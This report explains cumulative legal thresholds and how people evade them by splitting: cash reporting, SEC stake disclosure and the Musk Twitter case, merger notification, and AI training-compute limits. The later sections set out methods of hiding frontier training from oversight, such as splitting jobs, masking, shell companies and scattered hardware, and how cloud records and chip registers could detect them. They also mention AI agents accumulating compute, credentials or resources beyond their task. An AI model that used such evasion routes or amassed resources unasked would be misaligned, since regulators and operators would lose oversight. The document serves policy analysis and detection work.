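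A more detailed definition would give businesses more certainty, but it would also show evaders what to change. AMLA considered detailed rules for each sector and rejected them, partly because they would make circumvention easier. It chose general criteria for everyone, with fixed periods only where supervisors had seen serious inconsistency. This seems sensible, but AMLA's assessment of costs and benefits is entirely qualitative. AMLA said that data were unavailable and that collecting them would burden businesses too much. It therefore gave no estimate of how many innocent payments the criteria would link or how many deliberate splits they would miss.

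The criterion of shared digital infrastructure could expose one person who runs ten crypto accounts from the same laptop, but everyone in an office or a student residence may also share an internet address. If ten students each buy €150 worth of crypto on the same evening, their total is €1,500, above the €1,000 threshold for a full check. A firm that relied on the address alone would treat them as one customer. The same firm would correctly link five copies of an AI agent that buy from one server for one company. It needs another fact, such as a common source of funds, to tell the two cases apart.

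## Share stakes and mergers, where the law counts what is held

An investor who buys 1% of a company's shares every two months passes 5% with the sixth purchase, ten months after the first. If the company is publicly traded, US securities law then requires the investor to report the stake, however slowly it grew. A US bank, by contrast, counts a customer's cash separately for each business day.

Cash reports measure how much money moves, while the rules on share stakes count the total an investor holds after each purchase, which is closer to a measure of accumulated power. Someone who deposits $27,000 may spend it within a week, but someone who holds 6% of a company's voting shares normally has 6% of the votes for as long as they keep the shares. The total can also fall, so an investor who sells down to 4% is no longer over the threshold.

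Counting holdings also changes how people can evade the law. A customer who splits $27,000 into three deposits still deposits $27,000, but an investor who stops at 4.9% to avoid a report owns less of the company than one who goes on to 9%. The law therefore doesn't need to ban small or slow share purchases, but it does have to deal with people who divide a large stake among several owners.

### The 5% rule and people who act together

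Congress added Section 13(d) to the Securities Exchange Act in 1968 so that investors would know when someone was building up enough shares to change or influence the control of a company. Anyone who comes to own more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must file a public report, called Schedule 13D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2023, the SEC shortened the deadline from ten calendar days after passing 5% to five business days. An investor with less than 20% and no aim of influencing control can instead file a shorter report, Schedule 13G.

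The statute, as quoted in Bachinsky's *SEC Sues Elon Musk Over Twitter Stock Disclosures*, requires a report from a person who passes 5% "after acquiring directly or indirectly the beneficial ownership" of shares. A beneficial owner is someone who decides how to vote the shares or when to sell them, even if another name is on the register. An investor who holds 3% of a company's shares through each of two other companies that she controls therefore owns 6%. Under an anti-evasion clause in the SEC's rules, someone who uses a trust or a similar arrangement to shed ownership, as part of a plan to avoid reporting, still counts as the owner.

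Separate investors count as one person if they act as a group to acquire, hold, vote or sell a company's shares. Suppose three funds own 2% each and agree to vote together against the company's directors. The group must report because it holds 6%, even though no single fund has passed 5%. If the funds bought their shares independently because they had read the same research, they are not a group, even if they bought on the same day. The agreement need not be in writing, so the SEC may have to infer it from messages, meetings and the timing of purchases.

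A beneficial ownership test for AI agents would cover five copies controlled by one company, without proof that the copies had agreed on anything. The group test would be needed for agents that coordinate but have different operators. Agents built on the same AI model may also make the same purchases without communicating, and a test that requires an agreement would probably miss them.

### Elon Musk's Twitter shares

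In early 2022, Elon Musk bought a large stake in Twitter through a trust of which he was the sole trustee. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the following account. On January 31, Musk's wealth manager told a broker to start buying large blocks of shares but not to exceed 5%. In late February, the broker repeatedly suggested getting legal advice about the duty to report, and asked whether to keep buying past 5%. On March 8, the wealth manager, at Musk's direction, told the broker to continue.

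The trust passed 5% on March 14, and the broker told the wealth manager after trading closed that day. Under the ten-day deadline then in force, the report was due on March 24. By that evening the trust held more than 7%, because the law allows an investor to keep buying before the report is due. Under the current rule, the report would have been due on March 21.

Musk did not file on March 24, and the trust made five more purchases.

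| Date in 2022 | Shares bought (approximate) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 3.5 million | $38.20 |
| March 28 | 2.6 million | $38.77 |
| March 29 | 2.9 million | $40.30 |
| March 31 | 2.0 million | $38.82 |
| April 1 | 2.2 million | $39.34 |

In the same week, Musk privately told a Twitter director that he owned at least 7% of the company, and told others there that he was considering buying all of it. The shareholders selling to the trust knew none of this. Musk disclosed a stake of more than 9% before trading began on April 4, eleven days late, and the share price rose 27% that day, from $39.31 to $49.97.

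The SEC (2025) sued in January 2025, alleging that Musk had underpaid by at least $150 million. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of $144 million. The 13.2 million shares in the table cost about $516 million, and would have cost about $660 million at the closing price of April 4. This assumes that disclosure on March 24 would have raised the price just as far, although the stake was then nearer 7% than 9%.

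Section 13(d) imposes strict liability, so the SEC had to prove only that Musk's report was late. Unlike a prosecutor in a structuring case, it did not have to prove that he meant to hide anything. The SEC also kept its case narrow. Musk first used the short form for investors who do not seek influence, a day after accepting a seat on Twitter's board, but the law firm Sidley (2025) noted that the original complaint did not explicitly allege that he was ineligible to use it.

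Musk's lawyers challenged the law and did not dispute the dates, according to InvestmentNews' *Legal* (2026). They argued that section 13(d) violates free speech by forcing investors to reveal their strategies, and that the rule was too vague because it did not specify calendar or business days. Even ten business days would have ended on March 28, a week before Musk filed. They also argued that the SEC had singled Musk out and that its commissioners have unconstitutional protection from removal. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to dismiss the case in February 2026. *SEC v. Musk* (Ervine, 2026) reports only that Musk had not yet presented enough evidence of selective enforcement.

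The case did not go to trial. In December 2024 the SEC had asked for more than $200 million to settle, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million over SEC Twitter Stake Case*. In May 2026 it dropped its demand for the $150 million, added the trust as a defendant and proposed that the trust pay a $1.5 million penalty. The trust neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the SEC (2026) agreed to drop the case against Musk personally.

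Sooknanan approved the settlement on July 8, 2026, despite serious doubts, Gerut (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*. The SEC had never settled such a case with a trust alone, and Musk was this trust's only trustee and beneficiary. The SEC replied that it had not historically recovered gains in such cases and that the penalty was its largest for a late ownership report.

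The broker had worked out the total within hours of the purchase that took it past 5%, so the late report was not due to difficulty in counting. The penalty was 1% of the alleged saving, and an investor who expected to pay $1.5 million for a delay worth $150 million would have a strong financial reason to report late.

### Adding earlier holdings to a new purchase

The 5% report comes after the purchase. For larger deals, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice beforehand. The parties then usually wait 30 days while the agencies decide whether the deal would harm competition. Closing early can cost up to $54,540 a day, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

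The basic threshold of $133.9 million applies to what the buyer "will hold" as a result of the deal (DLA Piper, *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*), not to the price of the latest purchase. Unlike the threshold for cash reports, it is adjusted every year by the FTC to keep pace with the national economy. It was $126.4 million until February 2026. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the rule applies only if the parties are also of a certain size. There are many exemptions, including one for stakes of up to 10% held only as an investment.

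16 CFR 801.13 sets out how to add earlier holdings to a new purchase. Suppose a large company buys $60 million of shares in a competitor every January. If the share price stays the same, the third purchase will bring its holding to $180 million, so it must notify the agencies before making that purchase, regardless of how much time has passed since the earlier ones. The company must value its existing shares at their present price, so if the price doubles after the first purchase, the second will bring the total to $180 million and require a filing.

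A different rule applies to assets such as factories. The buyer adds to the new purchase only what it has acquired from the same seller in the past 180 days, or agreed to acquire in a letter of intent signed in that period. Three factories at $60 million each, bought two months apart, total $180 million, so the buyer must file before the third purchase. If the buyer leaves 200 days between purchases and signs no letter of intent covering them all, each factory counts alone and none requires a filing, although the buyer ends up with the same three factories. Merger law here counts a flow, so waiting resets the total, as it does for cash.

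The rule on who counts as the buyer is stricter and simpler than the one for cash reports. It treats the company or person at the top of the corporate structure, and everything they control, as one buyer. Control generally means having at least 50% of the votes or the power to appoint at least half of the directors. A company with five wholly owned subsidiaries must add up what all five hold.

### The clause against avoiding a merger filing

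Under another regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, the agencies disregard any arrangement that the parties make to avoid filing and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one of the regulation's examples, the owner of twenty hardware stores, each a separate corporation, sells them all to one buyer under five contracts on five successive days. Each contract is below the threshold, and the buyer does not have to add the stores from the earlier contracts because they no longer belong to the seller. The parties must still file as if they had made a single sale, because the avoidance clause applies.

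Like the structuring ban, the clause requires a purpose of avoidance, but its first consequence is that the seller and the buyer must file and wait, as they would have had to anyway. They face penalties if they close the deal without doing so.

Canon tested the clause in 2016, when it agreed to buy Toshiba's medical equipment business for about $6 billion. Toshiba transferred the business's voting shares to a new company for a nominal sum and sold Canon an option to obtain them later, so Canon had paid for the business without formally holding its voting shares. The US authorities called this a device to avoid the waiting period, and in 2019 the two companies agreed to pay $2.5 million each. As with Musk's trust, the penalty was tiny compared with the deal.

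### Buying a market one practice at a time

Suppose a company buys ten medical practices in one city, each from a different owner, for $50 million apiece. It has spent $500 million and may now employ most of the city's specialists, but it does not have to file for any of the purchases, because the rule adds up only what the buyer holds in each seller's business. The avoidance clause does not apply either, because the company never had a single $500 million deal to split.

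The agencies can still sue to challenge a deal at any time after it closes, even if the parties did not have to report it. In September 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP), which provides anesthesia in hospitals, and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that had helped create it. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC alleged that they had started with the largest anesthesia practice in Houston and then made a series of smaller "tuck-in" purchases across Texas, a strategy known as a roll-up. USAP took in more than a dozen practices and about 1,000 doctors, according to Brach Eichler's *FTC Reaches Deal to Restore Competition in Texas Anesthesia Market* (2026). The FTC said that the resulting price rises cost Texans tens of millions of dollars a year.

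Deciding whom to hold responsible for the total was difficult. In May 2024 Judge Kenneth Hoyt dismissed Welsh Carson from the case. By then the firm held only a minority stake in USAP, and the judge found that the FTC had not adequately alleged that the firm was still breaking the law. The FTC prepared a second case, which Welsh Carson settled in January 2025. The settlement required the firm to limit its involvement in USAP. It also required the firm to give notice of certain future purchases of anesthesia and other hospital-based practices, a duty that ordinary buyers do not have.

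USAP reached a preliminary settlement with the FTC in April 2026. The terms are confidential, but the FTC says they would restore a competitive market if USAP carries them out, and that it will go back to court if USAP does not. USAP (2026) says it has strong defences. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026) paused the case until November 18 and set aside USAP's request for judgment without a trial. The settlement therefore came before any decision on whether the purchases as a whole were illegal. A separate suit over the same purchases, brought on behalf of patients, is set for trial in January 2028, according to Becker's ASC's *Antitrust case against USAP paused amid settlement talks*.

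The Houston purchases that the FTC challenged took place between 2014 and 2020. If the FTC is right about the higher prices, patients and insurers will have paid them for years, even if USAP carries out the settlement in full. A filing requirement for later purchases in the series would have given the agencies a chance to object before the practices merged.

### A guideline for series of purchases

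The agencies addressed such series in their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which describe how they decide what to challenge. Guideline 8 allows them to consider the cumulative effect of several purchases "in the same or related business lines", including purchases below the filing threshold. The Guidelines do not bind the courts. They came from the Biden administration, but the FTC announced in February 2025 that it would keep using them, and they still applied in July 2026, according to Chambers. A Texas court struck down a longer filing form that the FTC had introduced in 2025, so companies have used the older form again since March 2026, but the thresholds and the method of adding up holdings did not change.

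Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, looked for cases under the new guideline. Between January 2024 and June 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft started 41 acquisitions. The agencies did not sue to block any of them, individually or as part of a series, although Alphabet alone had made eight related to AI.

Snyder blames a lack of evidence. When a company announces a purchase, the agencies can show what it is buying, but the harm they fear depends on what happens to the market afterwards. Courts want evidence that harm is likely, and theories of how a platform might entrench itself show only that harm is possible. Snyder points out that the same agencies continued to bring monopoly cases, where they can use years of past conduct as evidence.

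This explanation is plausible, but the 41 unchallenged deals don't prove it, because some may have been harmless and the agencies may have had other priorities. Guideline 8 is also hard to apply as a cumulative limit. It has no threshold or time window, and Snyder notes that it gives no criteria for deciding which purchases form a series. A company therefore cannot tell in advance which purchase will be one too many, and officials have to argue every case from the beginning.

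### Why shares are easy to count

The 5% rule works with little argument because every share of a given class is the same. Companies publish how many shares they have issued, and brokers record who has bought them, so Musk's broker only had to divide one number by another. Merger notification also depends on a price, which a stock exchange provides every trading day.

Factories have no such price. The buyer must value them at the higher of the purchase price and the fair market value, and fair market value is a matter of judgement. It also becomes harder to establish over time, as the buyer replaces machines and moves work between sites. That may be one reason the law adds up shares without a time limit but stops counting factories after 180 days.

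When a company buys whole businesses, the parties to a case may agree on every purchase and still disagree about how much of the market the company holds. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, mainly over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Nobody doubted that Meta owned both, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly in social media. The FTC appealed in January 2026. A company's share of a market depends on which competitors are counted in it, whereas Twitter's total number of shares was on record.

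Some of an AI agent's holdings are harder to count than others. A company can count 1,200 identical server leases almost as easily as shares, but it has no natural unit for adding them to a set of passwords, and no published total for working out whether the agent holds 5%.

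## Training compute and chips, the first cumulative limits in AI law

Computation has a natural unit, which a set of passwords lacks. An AI developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model across months of work and thousands of chips. The total is the model's training compute, which developers usually give in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Unlike an investor's stake in a company, it can only grow, because nobody can undo an operation that a chip has performed.

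From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Two current laws also set thresholds for total training operations. The threshold is 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 10,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of capacity, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

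### What goes into the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count operations under the AI Act. As a general rule, a developer includes all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

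Developers may leave safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of public data out of the total. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. This exception could matter a lot, because a distilled model may have much of its parent's ability while its total includes none of the compute used to train the parent.

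A developer can estimate the total from its hardware, as in the example of the 10,000 chips, or from the model itself. Training many language models takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

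The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice may be due before training starts, much as companies must report a large merger before closing it. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a capable model below the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

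SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) or other material modification by the developer. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the law requires transparency and incident reports, prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risks and sets penalties of up to $1 million. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot escape those duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

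### When another company changes the model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, releases it in Europe and fine-tunes it a year later with another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is now 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the Commission. The count has no time window, so waiting does not reset it.

The result may be different if another company does the fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning that uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations falls just short. Training the model has taken more than 10²⁵ operations in all, but neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the original developer did not do the extra training and the second company did too little. The Commission could still decide to cover the model.

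The European Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications at present to reach a third of the original model's compute. But the test refers to the compute used for "the modification", and the guidelines do not settle whether one company's successive modifications count together. In this example, two rounds of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would total half of the original compute, but each is only a quarter. A company that divided its fine-tuning this way could argue that neither round had made it responsible.

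California's definition has the opposite problem. It counts the compute used in the original training run as well as any the developer uses to modify a "preceding" model. Under a literal reading, a company that lightly fine-tuned someone else's 10²⁶-operation model would have its own frontier model and the duties that come with it. It is unclear whether California would apply the law this way.

### From split deposits to split computing jobs

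Dividing a training run into several jobs does not change a developer's duties under either law. If a customer splits $27,000 in cash evenly among three banks, no bank has to file a cash report. But a developer that trains one model in 20 jobs has still trained one model, and it knows the total computing power used, although nobody else may. Both laws rely heavily on developers' own estimates, so researchers have looked to the records of cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, as a second source of information.

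*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, modelled on those in banking, on anyone who buys a large amount of compute. The checks would establish who the customer is and who is behind it. As in banking, a customer can avoid the checks by splitting an order into parts that each fall below the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that cloud providers also keep records of large jobs, verify what customers report and sometimes enforce the rules.

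In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) built a detection method on that proposal. They define compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. In the simplest form, a developer runs a long training job as a sequence of shorter ones, each starting from the partly trained model the previous one produced. A developer can also run several jobs at the same time, each on its own share of the data, and have them exchange updates. Or it can disguise the work, which Seferis and Fist call masking, for example by making training look like a weather simulation.

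Their method rests on five assumptions, some much firmer than others.

| Assumption | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs | Plausible, given the cost, but it leaves out developers that own their chips |
| Cloud providers can record each job's hardware, duration, speed and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data | They already collect most of this |
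| Cloud providers know which customer runs which job | They have names, addresses and card details, which may not reveal who controls a company |
| Cloud providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body | Only partly in place |
| Developers want a finished model within about 18 months | Most large training runs take about 100 days |

The last assumption sets a modest goal. Seferis and Fist count their method as a success even if secret training remains possible, as long as an evader has to spread the work over three years or more, by which time other developers will have moved on.

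### How the method classifies jobs and adds them up

The cloud provider first sorts individual jobs. If a customer declares a job to be training, the provider treats it as such. Otherwise the provider compares the job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. Bandwidth is a useful sign of training because chips that train one model together normally have to exchange results constantly. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. The provider can ignore jobs that reach none.

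Seferis and Fist suggest screening any single job that reaches 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold of 10²⁶. This leaves room to add several jobs together before their total reaches the legal threshold. They would also set the speed threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Completing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the output of 2,100 H100s at half capacity.

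Masking does little against this step. A developer can add fake activity to a job, but the training operations must still run, and the provider can count them whatever they look like.

In the second step, the provider adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another. It separately adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two groups. If a sum reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs together exceed the speed threshold, someone inspects the customer.

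Seferis and Fist define compute structuring by its purpose, but their method does not test for purpose. Like the EU's rules on linked cash payments, it uses timing and other observable features to make connections, and it leaves the customer to explain the connected jobs.

### Twenty jobs that total 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 20 consecutive ten-day jobs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each. Every job is below both legal thresholds, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model passes the European threshold during the second job and the Californian one during the seventeenth, on about day 167.

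If the developer uses one account with one cloud provider, the method works easily. Each job uses six times the screening value of 10²⁴ operations and runs at almost seven times the speed threshold. The speed alone would trigger an inspection during the first job, more than five months before the total reached 10²⁶ operations.

Splitting the work into smaller jobs would not help the developer. If it ran 200 jobs of 6 × 10²³ operations, one a day, each would be below the screening value for total operations, but the speed would be the same as before. To stay below the speed threshold, it would have to spread the work over about 3.6 years.

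The method becomes much weaker when the developer spreads the jobs around.

| Where the 20 jobs run | Largest total one provider can see for one customer | What it takes to find the full total |
|---|---|---|
| One account with one provider | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The provider's own records |
| Five providers, four jobs each, under one name | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Shared records that identify the customer in the same way |
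| Twenty companies that the developer controls | 6 × 10²⁴ | KYC checks that reveal the common owner, and shared records if they use several providers |

Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud providers could share anonymous customer identifiers instead of legal names. This would protect privacy, but it works only if every provider gives the same customer the same identifier. Seferis and Fist consider the sharing technically easy but politically hard, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. Jobs split among twenty shell companies would be harder to detect, because the calculation starts from one customer's jobs. The calculation would also need records of finished jobs, but its starting list includes only jobs that are running or booked.

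The method will also flag innocent customers. A company that trained 20 unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would reach the same total, although each model stayed below 10²⁵. This is because the method adds up a customer's potentially related jobs, while both laws count operations per model. Any customer that rents a few thousand chips at once would also exceed the speed threshold. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford frontier training. However, many more can afford a few thousand chips.

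Seferis and Fist argue that the method would work if the five assumptions hold, but they did not test it on real customers and give no rate of false alarms or missed cases. They note that the public records of cloud jobs do not resemble frontier training, so a realistic test would need data that only the providers have.

They also identify one case in which the method fails. Jobs that run side by side are linked by the data they exchange, and if developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, there may be too little data to link them. Researchers have already cut that exchange about 500-fold in small experiments. If each exchange came to 800 gigabytes and training took 100,000 steps, such a cut would reduce the traffic from 80,000 terabytes to 160, which a cloud provider could still notice.

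### Hardware outside the cloud

Cloud records do not cover a developer that buys its own chips and does not disclose them. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, simulated a well-funded developer that trains one model on many small groups of chips at separate sites. Each group is too small to require registration under a 2025 proposal for an international agreement. The proposed limit is not existing law, and it is the strictest Rahman found.

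| Threshold for one model | Where it comes from | Estimated cost of the hidden hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | The proposed international agreement, as a ban | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

The hardware cost rises much faster than the compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations multiplies the cost by about 19, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ multiplies it by more than 120. Separate sites work together less efficiently as their number grows, and small sites restrict the size of the model. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

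Nobody would spend $3.8 billion to avoid California's law, which does not stop anyone from training a model and has a maximum penalty of $1 million. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive today, but is more concerned about what developers would do if a future rule prohibited them from training large models. The $1.6 million estimate is the most worrying in that case, because thousands of companies could afford it.

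These figures are uncertain, especially the largest. The biggest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with much smaller models and at most 16 copies training in parallel, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers it a robust finding that hidden hardware could cross the thresholds, but sees substantial uncertainty in the precise numbers above 10²⁶.

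Rahman's simulation favours the evader by assuming that the developer has enough good training data and up to about two years to finish, and that its sites never hold each other up. In six months the same hardware would perform only about a quarter as many operations, so a hurried evader would have to buy more of it. However, Rahman counts only the useful part of the work, whereas the laws count every operation, so a hidden run would cross a legal threshold earlier than the simulation implies.

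Rahman also rated possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private evaders | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips that can verify their location | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
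| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip register works well against this kind of evasion because scattered hardware is inefficient, so the evader needs more chips than an open competitor. But most chips already in use have no way to verify their location. Whistleblowers become more likely with more sites, since someone has to install and maintain the machines at each one. The memory rule would close a gap in proposals based only on speed, and Rahman estimates that it would make a hidden 10²⁵ model about 50% more expensive.

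Rahman also recommends ordinary financial investigation, and compares it with the way authorities detect structured cash. An evader can keep each site below the registration limit, but buying $31 million worth of chips still leaves invoices, which a company's auditors or bank might see even if no AI regulator did.

Seferis and Fist are more optimistic than Rahman about detecting the data that jobs exchange, partly because they consider a different observer. A cloud provider can see which of its customers' jobs send data to each other, but an internet company sees only encrypted traffic between two addresses. Cloud providers' records are therefore useful mainly for rented chips, and a register would have to cover the chips that developers own.

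### A yearly allowance of chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have limited how many chips a foreign buyer could accumulate in a year. In most countries, a buyer could have received chips with the combined performance of about 1,700 H100s per calendar year without a licence. Larger orders would have needed a licence and would generally have counted towards a national cap, about 50,000 H100s over three years for most countries.

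This was a cumulative quota, and it measured the chips' combined performance instead of their number, so a buyer could not get more computing power by choosing fewer, faster chips. But it limited only what a buyer acquired each year. A buyer that used its full allowance each year would have had about 5,100 H100s after three years, and one that ordered in December and again in January could have received 3,400 within weeks. Small orders also did not count towards the national cap. Ten companies with a common owner could each have claimed an allowance unless the authorities discovered the connection.

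The quota would have slowed large training runs more than it prevented them. With 1,700 H100s running at half capacity, a buyer could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than five months, but 10²⁶ would take almost four years.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most buyers and sellers would have had to comply, so the quota provides no evidence of how buyers would have responded. US chip controls have otherwise depended mainly on each chip's performance, destination and user. A January 2026 rule on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 again used a running total. It limited an exporter's shipments of a chip to China to half of what it sold to customers in the United States. That total is counted by product and country, so it does not show how many chips any one buyer has collected.

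### Better algorithms under a fixed threshold

Inflation causes the $10,000 cash threshold to cover more transactions each year, but technical progress has the opposite effect on a compute threshold, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023, when the US executive order adopted that number, would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below the European threshold as well.

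Larger budgets work against this. Rahman cites estimates that spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these would increase the compute used in the largest runs almost fivefold a year. The largest models may therefore stay above a fixed threshold while increasingly capable ones appear below it.

Evidence of this came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

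By this count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic could still have duties under SB 53 because of a larger model, but the law's requirements for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. Many of the smaller models may still exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵, since "under 10²⁶" includes counts well above that. Anthropic may also have counted differently from the Commission, for example in how it treated privately generated data.

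In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes training done after pre-training. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored hardware might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models and that the strongest ones probably used more compute. If the most dangerous capabilities still require very large training runs, a threshold of 10²⁶ could cover them for some time.

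Lawmakers could lower the thresholds. The Commission can adjust the European one, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027. But a threshold of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would also cover many developers whose methods are years behind the best and whose models are therefore weaker. Lawmakers would also have to lower it again the next year.

Another option is to measure the results of training instead of its inputs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that this measure misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would combine tests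 of the finished model with evidence of whether it can escape monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors.

A developer could not evade a test of the finished model by splitting the training run. But a regulator can run that test only after the model exists and only if it knows about the model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Secret training also becomes cheaper as algorithms improve. If the abilities that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 now take 3.7 × 10²⁴, the hidden hardware would cost between $1.6 million and $31 million instead of $3.8 billion, according to Rahman's estimates.

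## Limits already placed on what AI agents may acquire

Thresholds on training compute apply to a model's developer. Once the model runs as an agent, the limits on what it acquires come mostly from the company that trained it, the operator that deploys it and the firms that supply its payment cards and servers. Some of these limits cap a total, but only for one task, one card or one bill. None would cover an agent's rented servers and collected passwords together.

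### What OpenAI tells its models about resources

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". A model could consider such things only as a means of following its instructions.

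Whether an agent breaks this rule depends on its aim. An agent that collects passwords for their own sake breaks it with the first password, but an agent can rent 1,200 servers without breaking it if its task calls for them. But Omohundro's chess robot sought more compute only to win, so if a user had told it to win, it could have defended every purchase as part of its task.

A second rule covers the robot better. OpenAI listed resource acquisition, along with hacking, deception and starting sub-agents, among the high-risk activities that a model may not carry out without explicit authorisation. This rule requires permission for the kind of act, so an operator who tells an agent to buy supplies has authorised the first order and, unless the instructions set a further limit, the four-hundredth as well.

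The closest thing to a cumulative limit is OpenAI's "scope of autonomy", an understanding between the user and the model about what the model may do alone. It covers the steps the model may take, the time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a set format, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. The model must stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

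In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18 and doesn't mention a budget. The model proposes a plan with a total spending limit of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It asks the user to confirm the plan and has no authority to spend until they do. The limit covers flights, hotel and local transport combined, so keeping each booking cheap is not enough to stay within it.

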